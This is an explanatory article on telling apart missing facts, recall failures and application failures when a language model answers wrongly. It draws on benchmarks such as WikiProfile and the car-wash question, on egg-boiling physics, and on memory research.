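# How to tell recall failures from application failures when a language model does not use a fact it knows

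## Why a wrong answer does not show whether a fact was missing

During training, a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. These parameters end up encoding many facts, so the model can answer many questions without documents or tools. Researchers call what it can produce this way parametric knowledge. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacked a fact, because models regularly state a fact correctly when asked for it and then fail a problem that depends on it. Several tests now exist for finding out why.

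A boiled egg makes a simple imaginary case. A tester asks a model at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres, and the model answers, correctly, about 90 °C. In a new conversation the tester asks how long to boil a medium egg, straight from the fridge, for a soft yolk in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres. The model answers four and a half minutes, which is the sea-level time. The physicist Williams, in *The science of boiling an egg*, treats the egg as a uniform sphere and finds that, for a given egg, the cooking time is proportional to

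ln [0.76 × (T_egg − T_water) / (T_yolk − T_water)],

where the yolk sets at roughly 63 °C. For an egg at 4 °C the logarithm is about 0.68 in water at 100 °C and about 0.88 in water at 90 °C. The egg in the hut therefore needs some 30% longer, or just under six minutes. Even that may be too short: Williams reports a "three-minute egg" that took five minutes at an observatory at 1,917 metres, more than the formula predicts. A bigger flame does not help either, as the US Department of Agriculture, or USDA, tells cooks, because water at a full boil gets no hotter.

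### Four causes of the same answer

Someone who sees only the answer of four and a half minutes cannot tell what went wrong. The model may never have stored the link between altitude and boiling point. In practice, a fact counts as missing when the model shows no sign of having stored it under any prompt tried. Small models have many missing facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, had not stored about 85% of them, while the leading models had stored nearly all.

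The model may also have stored the fact but not produce it when asked directly, which is a recall failure on request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives an example. A model that had learned new capitals from sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" completed that sentence for nearly every country in the test, yet almost never gave the capital after the prompt "Capital of X:". A second model had the same training on the new capitals but had earlier seen other capitals in several forms of request. It gave the capital after the short prompt 97.7% of the time. A tester who tried only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that the first model lacked the facts.

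In a recall failure in context, the model can state the fact when asked but does not bring it up while solving the problem. It answers the egg question as if the hut were at sea level because nothing in the question prompted it to recall the boiling point. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a user wants to have a car cleaned and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six of seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, although the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes such errors to a failure to activate knowledge in context, with the model falling back on the usual advice for short distances. This explanation holds only if the model can state the constraint when asked.

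Finally, the model can give a wrong answer even when the fact is in the question or in its own working. This is an application failure. For example, the model might write that water boils at 90 °C in the hut, then reason that the egg needs no extra time because the water boils sooner.

These causes can occur together in one set of results. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sixty kinds of problem from five sciences, each solvable with a formula from a university course. On the economics problems, the model got 88.3% right and worked from the formula in all 600 solutions. The researchers then added ten solved examples to the prompt, which were consistent with the same formula but showed only inputs and answers. Accuracy fell to 72.7%, and about a fifth of the solutions replaced some or all of the formula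 with guesses interpolated from the examples. The model clearly still knew the economics. But by the paper's counts, the solutions that dropped the formula account for only about half of the lost accuracy, and the rest comes from solutions that kept it and were wrong more often. In geoscience, the model scored 55.3% without examples, and the researchers trace errors there to a formula that it recalled correctly but applied with the wrong parameter convention.

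Reading the working behind a wrong answer does not reliably show whether the model lacked the fact. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models and had another model, GPT-5.4, read the working behind each one. Where the recalled fact was itself the answer, the judge attributed 69.8% of errors to knowledge and 21.1% to application. Where the model had to apply the fact to a case, each accounted for roughly 37% to 45%. The type of question therefore affects how likely each kind of error is, but it does not settle any single case. "Knowledge failure" in this scheme also includes answers in which the model never engaged the required rule, so the category combines missing facts with both kinds of recall failure. A judge that has only the working cannot separate them, because the working does not show what the model would have said if asked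 for the fact directly.

### Context, sampling and thinking

A fact can reach a model's answer from its parameters or from its context, which complicates any test. The context is everything the model reads before it writes the next word: instructions, documents, the question and the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The two routes differ greatly in reliability. *ImplicitHop* (2026) compared them on questions that link several facts. With the facts in the prompt, three large models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three links. From memory, they got 37% to 64% right on chains of two links, although they knew every fact involved.

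This is why the tester asked about the egg in a new conversation. If the question about boiling points had come first in the same conversation, "90 °C" would have been in the context, and a wrong cooking time would have suggested an application failure. In a new conversation, the model could also have failed to recall the boiling point.

Models also answer partly by chance. They write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually drawing each at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the candidates with the most weight. The same question can get 90 °C on one try and 95 °C on the next, so a single wrong egg time may just be an unlucky draw. Calderon and colleagues took eight answers to every question and counted a question as answered only if more than half of the gradable answers were right. This threshold is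 lenient, but they report that their findings hold under others.

Failure on every try does not prove that a fact is absent. *From Storage to Access* (2026) points out that a model's single most likely answer gives only a lower bound on what it has stored. More tries can raise that bound, but it remains a lower bound. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) has the same difficulty when it sorts failed problems by whether the model could have solved them alone. If none of the sampled continuations succeeds, the paper classifies the failure as a knowledge problem, but it concedes that no finite number of samples can prove that the model could not have succeeded.

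Thinking is text that a model writes before its answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because the developer trained the model to do so. It gives the model more chances to recall a fact. A model that answers the egg question immediately may say four and a half minutes, but the same model may get it right after writing a paragraph about air pressure. Results with thinking off are weak evidence of how the model performs with thinking on, so testers need to report whether thinking was on.

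### Four measurements

The egg answer alone doesn't show which of the four causes produced it, so the tester also has to collect related answers. Most studies of the problem use some version of the following.

| Measurement | In the egg case | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Statement check | In a fresh conversation, ask at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres | Whether the model can state the fact on request |
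| Applied question | Ask for the egg's cooking time at 3,000 metres, without mentioning boiling points | Whether the fact makes its way into an answer that depends on it |
| Supplied-fact condition | Ask the egg question again, with "water boils at about 90 °C here" in the prompt | Whether the error survives once the fact is in view |
| Recall-first condition | Ask the egg question again, with an instruction to write down the relevant facts before solving | Whether the model can find the fact by itself when told to look |

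In the supplied-fact condition, the tester chooses the fact. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) does this on a large scale. A strong model extracts the separate pieces of knowledge from a worked solution, and the researchers place them in the prompt of the model under test. Including a fact in the prompt also implies that it is relevant. In the recall-first condition, the tester provides neither the fact nor this hint, and instead asks for relevant facts in general. The model must select the facts itself, and it may list the ideal pan size but leave out the altitude.

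A small experiment in *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows how extra measurements can help explain wrong answers. The experimenters wrote new facts into a memory module attached to a language model, then asked 50 questions that each required two of those facts in sequence. The model answered 13 correctly, and 27 when the prompt supplied the intermediate item. So in many of the failures, the model could use an item it had not retrieved itself. The 23 questions it still got wrong are harder to interpret, because it had to recall the second fact unaided and may have failed there rather than in combining the two facts. With only 50 questions, these proportions are rough.

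### Availability and accessibility

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) distinguishes between available information, which a person's memory holds, and accessible information, which the person can retrieve at a given moment. Tulving and Pearlstone read lists of words to 929 high-school students around Toronto, naming a category, such as "weapons", before the words that belonged to it, such as "bomb" and "cannon". Half of the students then wrote down what they remembered on blank lines, and the other half had the category names printed on the sheet. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, a gain of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the difference had to arise at recall. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for guessing on the list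 with the smallest reliable gain and found that it explained about 0.16 of a word per student, less than a tenth of the gain. They concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible. Accessibility also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment by Tulving with three recall tests in a row on one list, in which only about half of the words came back every time.

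The method carries over to models fairly directly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from just starting the reply. But the correct first token also narrows down the candidates, much as a category name does, so Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the model had stored the answers.

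### Why the cause matters

Finding the cause matters because the fixes differ. Calderon and Yona write in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (2026), a summary for Google Research, that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while recall failures may be fixed by training the finished model further or letting it think longer. Looking the fact up and pasting it into the prompt should work for a missing fact and for either kind of recall failure. It does little for an application failure, and Kim and colleagues found that many errors persisted after they supplied the required knowledge.

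Assuming that a wrong answer means a missing fact can waste a lot of training. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught new biomedical and academic facts to six models of one to eight billion parameters. The models could repeat more than 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two together. More training on the same facts could have taught them little. Copying a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another at least doubled the score on chained questions without adding any information. This was a best case, since the researchers picked the most effective pair of layers after seeing the results.

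The cause of a wrong answer also affects what we can say the model believes. People can believe something without having it in mind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the front of their mind at any one time. So the hut answer does not show that the model lacks the belief about boiling points. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who believes something is typically disposed to treat it as true whenever it is relevant to their reasoning. The model did not do this when it answered about the egg, which counts against saying that it has the belief.

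Philosophers have described people who know something but fail to use it. In *Fragmentation and Information Access*, Elga and Rayo propose describing a mind by an "access table", which lists what information is available for which purpose, instead of by a single stock of beliefs. For example, someone can know a word but fail to think of it when a puzzle calls for it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel holds that when people sincerely assert one thing but are disposed to act on another, it is not quite right to say either that they believe what they assert or that they don't. A recall failure in context looks much like one of these in-between cases. A missing fact does not, because there is no belief to ascribe, and an application failure mostly casts doubt on the model's reasoning.

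Researchers who test belief in models have counted using a fact as part of believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F, and tested whether it would both repeat them when questioned and act on them when writing code for a smart oven. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the remaining responses well. But all 16 prompts explicitly concerned the same unknown. The egg question never mentions the boiling point, and a model that answers consistently when asked about a subject may still leave it out when the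 prompt doesn't mention it.

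## Checking that the model can state the fact

In the statement check for the egg problem, the tester asks the model at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres. Before asking, the tester has to decide whether to offer answer options, how many wordings to try, whether the model may think first, how many answers to collect and how many of them must be right. If the check is too hard, the tester will conclude that the model lacks facts it can in fact use. A check that is too easy lets the model pass on facts it can barely state, and the tester will later wrongly blame the resulting mistakes on the problem's context or the model's reasoning.

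### Why the conversation must be new

Asking about the boiling point and then about the egg in one conversation would accidentally turn the egg question into a supplied-fact condition. Swapping the order does not help, because the model's working on the egg question may already contain a boiling point, right or wrong, when the tester asks for one.

Text unrelated to the fact can also interfere. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets statements in a prompt against facts that models memorised in training. Its experiments show that both the wording of the question and unrelated prose can substantially change how much a model relies on memory. In a chat product, opening a new window may not keep out other text, because some products carry notes from one conversation to the next or search the web without being asked. The tester has to switch both features off, and should keep the model version and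 any standing instructions the same for the check and the applied question.

### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built their study around a benchmark called WikiProfile, in effect a very large statement check. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that would not change over time from the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the text. For instance, the page on the Scottish band Love and Money (the subject) names Bobby Paterson (the object) as the bassist who founded it with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Gemini wrote the questions, and a further step used Google Search to find rival answers. One faulty question was enough to discard a fact. The researchers then reviewed by hand the 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them, leaving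 2,150 facts in the benchmark.

Each fact has ten questions. Two test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model reads the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name would appear and has to continue it. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more questions leave out the Wikipedia text. Two of these ask who the bassist is, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday language, and two ask which band Paterson helped to found. The last four repeat these four as multiple-choice questions with four options each.

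Gemini marked each model's eight answers to a question, and the question's grade is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

The score excludes refusals and vague answers, so three right answers, one wrong answer and four ungradable ones give 0.75, above the pass mark of 0.5. A fact counts as "encoded", the paper's word for stored, if the model passes at least one of the two source-text questions with thinking off. It counts as "known" only if the model passes all four of the direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues made the second test stricter because reproducing a fact once, in any setting, is evidence that the model has stored it, whereas a model that knows a fact should still be able to state it when the wording or direction of the question changes.

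Combining the two criteria, with thinking on and off, gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each for four of the models.

| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
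| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An encoding failure means that the model lacks the fact, as far as outside testing can show. The next two profiles are both failures to recall a stored fact on request, and thinking fixes only the second. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11% to 12% with thinking. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, missing facts fell from 85% to 23%, but recall failures that thinking did not fix rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

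The other nine models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, and the study included none from Anthropic, so the percentages describe one generation of models from two companies. The percentages also may not improve with every release. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 but had stored fewer of the facts (92%) and had more lasting recall failures (18%).

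Recall was worst for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without thinking it recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. All the leading models in the study followed this pattern. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in training text, but a tester who gets a wrong answer about something obscure should not assume that a large model has never stored it.

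### Free answers and multiple choice

People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to produce it, and the same holds for models. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge proposed cures before they learned to name the right ones. For a while, a model could judge cures well above chance but name almost none.

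The gap also appears in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. When Davidson and colleagues asked it for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it gave the right score about half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time when they proposed it and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Yes-or-no questions can also hide a conflict between old and new answers. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their smaller models with a new answer for each invented fact, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one. A tester who asks only "Is it X?" could therefore conclude that a model knows the current value when it would accept the outdated one just as readily.

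Multiple-choice tests can also miss a loss in a model's ability to state facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in the model's own words, fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after further training on example responses, while its multiple-choice accuracy on matched facts barely changed.

The statement check should not list possible boiling points, because an applied question doesn't list them either. Multiple choice is more useful after the model has failed to state the fact, because reliably picking the right option is some evidence that the fact is not missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the model is to pass by guessing. If it gives eight answers and must get more than half right, a model that guesses blindly passes about 3% of the time with four options and about 36% of the time on a yes-or-no question.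 Guesses are rarely blind, so wrong options such as 85 °C and 95 °C have to be plausible and of the same kind as the right one.

### Forward and reverse questions

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B, which researchers call the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse, so a fair test needs a relation that has one. The film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but other films may have too, so the question of which film premiered there may have no single answer. Calderon and colleagues fixed this question by adding the director's name.

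The reversal curse is mild but widespread in WikiProfile. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When the models could choose from four options, the gap shrank or disappeared, and nine models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, since a model that recognises the answer must have stored the link in both directions.

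That conclusion goes further than the evidence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with methods that overcome the reversal curse. Ordinary next-word training left reverse accuracy near 0% on facts that the models had seen in only one direction. Methods that hid parts of a sentence and had the model fill them in raised it, to as much as 100% on the simplest data. But when the researchers never hid A, so that the model never had to predict it, reverse accuracy fell back to 0%. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, which suggests that the models had learned two separate entries. If so, a model can have one entry and lack the other, and a failed reverse question may mean that the model lacks a fact. The experiments used small models and mostly invented facts, and the researchers looked only for simple,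 linear links between the entries.

Another possible explanation for the multiple-choice result is that the model used only the forward fact. When "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall the band's bassist and match that name to the one in the question, without needing a reverse link. Davidson and colleagues' finding also means that a reverse link may be strong enough for the model to recognise the answer but too weak for it to produce the answer.

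In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that counted as not known without thinking failed only on the reverse questions, so dropping those questions would cut the headline share of facts that the models failed to recall by nearly half. The dispute matters less for diagnosing a wrong answer, because an applied question usually needs the fact in only one direction. The egg problem, for example, requires going from altitude to boiling point. A model that cannot say at what altitude water boils at 90 °C may still have the knowledge that problem requires, so the check should test the fact in the direction the problem uses.

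### Wording, thinking, samples and the pass mark

Changes of wording seem to matter less than many people think. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the Wikipedia-like wording with the everyday one, across all models, with and without thinking. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies to rigid grading. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates when a mechanical rule scored the options. When another model graded the answers by meaning, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

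These are averages, though, and a diagnosis concerns one fact at a time. The overall rate can be the same for two wordings even when some facts pass only in the first and others only in the second. Hua and colleagues also had people judge one model's answers to 50 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, under all 12 templates. The verdict stayed the same for 44 of the questions (88%) and depended on the template for the other six. Narrow training can also make the form of a request decisive, as with the model in the first section that completed "The capital of X is Y" but failed on "Capital of X:". Asking for the fact in a second wording takes little effort and helps catch such cases.

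When the answer is a number, the tester should fix the acceptable range before seeing any answers, because graders can disagree about approximate ones. In WikiProfile, the reference answer for the number of iPhone 11s Apple had sold by March 2022 is 159.2 million. When a model answered "approximately 160 million", Gemini marked it right and a grader based on GPT-5 marked it wrong. Such disagreements are rare, since the two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, but many applied questions depend on a number.

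Whether to let the model think during the check depends on the check's purpose. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off when testing whether a model had stored a fact, because a model that thinks can work out a fact it has not stored. For example, it might infer that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk because it knows that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands. Similarly, a model could calculate the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres from the air pressure. A check that allows this is a poor test of storage, but it is adequate for diagnosing a failure on the egg problem if the model may also think while solving that problem. A diagnostic check should therefore use the same thinking setting as the problem.

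Eight samples per question are enough to compare models. Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew subsets of their answers and found that, with eight per question, the share of facts above the pass mark was stable to within about half a percentage point. Eight samples are less reliable for judging a single fact. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time will get more than half of eight answers right in 99.5% of checks, but one that gives it 60% of the time will do so in only 59%. The result is also less reliable when a model has to pass several questions. A model that is right 75% of the time on each of WikiProfile's four questions would pass all four only about 62% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

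Even when Calderon and colleagues required 99% of the gradable answers to be right, the leading models had stored nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. The pass mark matters much more when a question has several right answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 such questions about obscure facts, and reports that even leading models give one of the answers far more often than they give them all. The best open-weight model gave the complete set on 52% of the questions, and open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. If an applied problem needs the whole set, such as every drug that interacts with a given medicine, naming one should not count as a pass.

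### Can the source text give the answer away?

WikiProfile's storage test shows the model about a hundred words of the original article. That much text narrows down what can come next, and the test can't distinguish a good guess from a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their instructions for selecting facts rule out obvious completions, such as the country that follows "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". But the instructions also give "tennis player" as an excellent target after a passage that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional. Someone who had never heard of Broady could get that right by trying a few sports. The selected facts had to pass further checks, but some guessable ones may remain.

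Results from small models give a rough idea of how many answers can be guessed from the passage. Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and passed the storage test on only 14% of the facts, some of which it must have stored. So most of the answers can't be guessed from the text alone, at least by a weak guesser. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. If passing the storage test were mostly luck, the two rates should be closer.

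Sok and colleagues tested a similar objection, that their first-token cue might let a model guess Paris from "P" without knowing where the 1900 Olympics took place. They paired questions of the same type and gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of the partner question's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had found the two tokens about equally likely. Either token usually made the model abandon its original answer, so even a wrong cue steers the model. But four models continued more confidently from the correct token than from the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models therefore responded to more than the information in the cue, though the margin is modest.

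Cues look less reliable when checked against sampling. Sok and colleagues ran this check on two models. The larger, Llama 3.1 70B, had corrected some of its errors when given the first token as a cue. With 16 attempts and written reasoning but no cue, it got 62% of those questions right. The rest could be guesses, or facts that need a stronger reminder. WikiProfile has no control of this kind, so its figure of 95% to 98% probably includes some correct guesses. It may also leave out facts that the models had stored but did not recall in response to either source-text question.

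### Facts that a model ranks first but never states

Some stored facts may be out of reach of any ordinary check. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They collect right and wrong candidate answers to a question, score each one, and compute

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

K is 1 when the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. An outside score can be, for example, the probability that the model would write the answer. The inside score comes from a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. The model is said to have hidden knowledge if the inside score gives a higher K than any outside score.

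One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and ranking by probability puts the right answer higher in three of them. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly and scored "Volvo Buses" highest, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

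Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 such questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. K was on average 40% higher when computed from the model's internal states than from the best score based on its outputs. On 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, but the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate.

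Whether the models count as knowing these facts depends on what the knowledge is needed for. The information seems to be in the models, and extracting it would be useful. Taking each model's most likely answer gave 21% accuracy. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples gave 24%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised this to 32%. However, the researchers built the classifier and trained it on other questions, and the models do not use it when they answer. Luck also plays some part in perfect rankings, since a random ordering of the six Volvo candidates would put both right answers on top one time in 15. But luck cannot explain the overall result, because the inside score was higher than the outside ones for all three models and all four kinds of question.

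For diagnosis, a fact that the model stores but cannot state is best treated as not known. Failing to state it when asked is a recall failure. When an applied question depends on such a fact and the model answers wrongly, the tester has no reason to blame the context of the problem, because the model would have failed without it. A tester who sees only the model's answers will probably record the fact as missing, because asking repeatedly will not reveal that it is stored.

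### A recommended check

The tester should first write down the fact in the form that the applied question needs, with the range of acceptable answers. For the egg problem, this might be "water boils at 89 °C to 91 °C at 3,000 metres". A model can state the rule that water boils at a lower temperature higher up without knowing this number. The tester then asks for the fact in an open-ended question that runs in the same direction as the problem (here, from altitude to boiling point), with the same thinking setting. Asking two wordings of the question in eight new conversations each gives 16 answers, and "I don't know" counts as a failure to state the fact.

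A sensible pass mark is 14 out of 16. A fact that the model states correctly 95% of the time will pass about 96% of checks, and one that it states correctly 60% of the time will pass about 2%. Facts that fall short are worth retesting, first with thinking on if it was off, then with a passage like those in which the model probably encountered the fact, and then with multiple choice. Reliable success on any of these suggests that the model knows the fact but failed to recall it when asked, though thinking may have let it derive the fact, and the passage or answer choices may have helped it guess. If the model fails them all, the tester can provisionally treat the fact as one the model doesn't know.

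A looser check can make a failure to state the fact look like a failure at a later stage. Suppose a model states the boiling point correctly in five conversations out of eight, then answers the egg question correctly in five out of eight. With a pass mark of one half, the three wrong egg answers look like recall failures in context or application failures. But the model may have missed the boiling point as often as it does when asked directly. Reporting both rates instead of only a pass makes this visible. If the model stated the boiling point correctly all eight times but answered the egg question correctly only twice, that would suggest a failure at a later stage.

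A stricter check classifies more errors as recall failures and also changes which facts remain. Requiring correct answers to all four WikiProfile questions removes facts that the model misses only when asked in reverse, and favours popular facts over obscure ones, so applied questions built on the remaining facts may make the model look better than it is. With thinking off, about 26% of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and about 34% for GPT-5 meet the "encoded" criterion but not the "known" one. If the model gets an applied question wrong that depends on one of these facts, a tester who accepts "encoded" as a pass will look for the cause in the problem or the reasoning, while a tester who requires "known" will attribute the same error to a failure to recall the fact on request.

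## Writing scenarios whose right answer depends on the fact

After the statement check, the tester needs an applied question that the model will get right if it uses the fact and wrong if it doesn't. The wording must not hint at the fact, and the model should not be able to reach the right answer without the fact, whether by habit or by guessing. Everything else the question requires should be easy for the model, because otherwise a wrong answer may come from some other mistake, such as an arithmetic error.

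The egg question doesn't meet this standard. A model can get from "3,000 metres" to a longer cooking time through the kitchen rule that food takes longer at altitude, without using the boiling point. A model that does recall the boiling point, 90 °C, still has to convert it into a cooking time, which takes a logarithm. If the model answers eight minutes, the tester can't tell whether it used the boiling point and got the conversion wrong or just added a few minutes for the altitude.

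A question about the same fact can be much simpler. Suppose a recipe says to hold water at 95 °C for ten minutes, and the cook has only an open pot in the hut. The tester asks whether the cook can follow the recipe. The right answer is no, because the water boils at about 90 °C and gets no hotter. Besides recalling the fact, the model only has to compare two numbers. A model that says no to any question about cooking on a mountain would also be right, so the tester asks a second version in which the recipe says 85 °C and the answer is yes. A model that knows only that water boils at a lower temperature higher up doesn't know enough to work out that the two answers differ.

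Extra requests in a question can let the model avoid the fact. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this a sub-task escape in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* and screen for it. In one of their items, a landscaper has to carry 300 kg of sand in an ordinary funnel, at most 8 kg at a time, and asks how many trips that will take and what they will cost. The sand would run out of the bottom. If the landscaper had also asked where to buy sand, a model could have answered that part well without considering the funnel. To catch such cases, Wu and colleagues remove all the numbers, prices and times, then check that the impossible step remains and that the final question still depends on it.

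The tester should also finalize the questions before trying them on the model. Wu and colleagues kept items that a strong model had failed, and the four models they used for this selection were among the 12 they then evaluated. The best of the 12, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the 1,145 items. As they acknowledge, a set built this way exposes weaknesses but does not show how often they occur in everyday use.

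### The car-wash question

The first section's question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash spread on social media in February 2026, with the distance given as 50 metres. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich required each model to choose walking or driving and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 chose driving on the first try. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five chose driving every time and 33 never did. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose walking.

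The question is useful as a test because it never mentions where the car has to be, it takes one step of reasoning, and the habit of walking short distances leads to the wrong answer. But it has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time, and a model can choose driving for reasons unrelated to where the car is. Perplexity's model Sonar first chose driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

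Mentioning the constraint doesn't guarantee the right choice either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) scores the model's choice separately from whether it mentions the constraint. In one of its setups, the model chose driving in six of 20 replies, and only two of those six mentioned that the car had to be at the wash.

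In a poll of 10,000 people that Wunderlich commissioned, 71.5% chose the right answer, driving. The rest may have answered carelessly or understood the question differently, and we can't tell which from the poll. The question is also famous, so newer models' training data may include it along with the answer. A tester therefore needs new scenarios of the same kind, and needs to know whether a right answer comes from the fact.

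### Varying the distance

*The Model Says Walk* tackles this by removing the constraint and checking whether the answer changes. Its first experiment used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let the researchers read off the probability that a model gives to each answer and compute

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive).

A positive s means that walking is more likely than driving. At s = 4.9, for example, it is about 130 times as likely. The models had to answer without thinking first.

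The researchers varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to the coffee shop is sensible if it is near, but a model that relied on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash should favour driving there at every distance. In six of the seven models, s for the car wash was positive at short distances, favouring walking, and fell below zero only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The car-wash curve was similar in shape to the coffee-shop curve but lower. For Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, s at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and the model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore influenced the answer but did not decide it. The curves were also alike when the user wanted to fill the tank at a petrol station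 or replace a flat tyre, with correlations of at least 0.80 for every model in every scenario.

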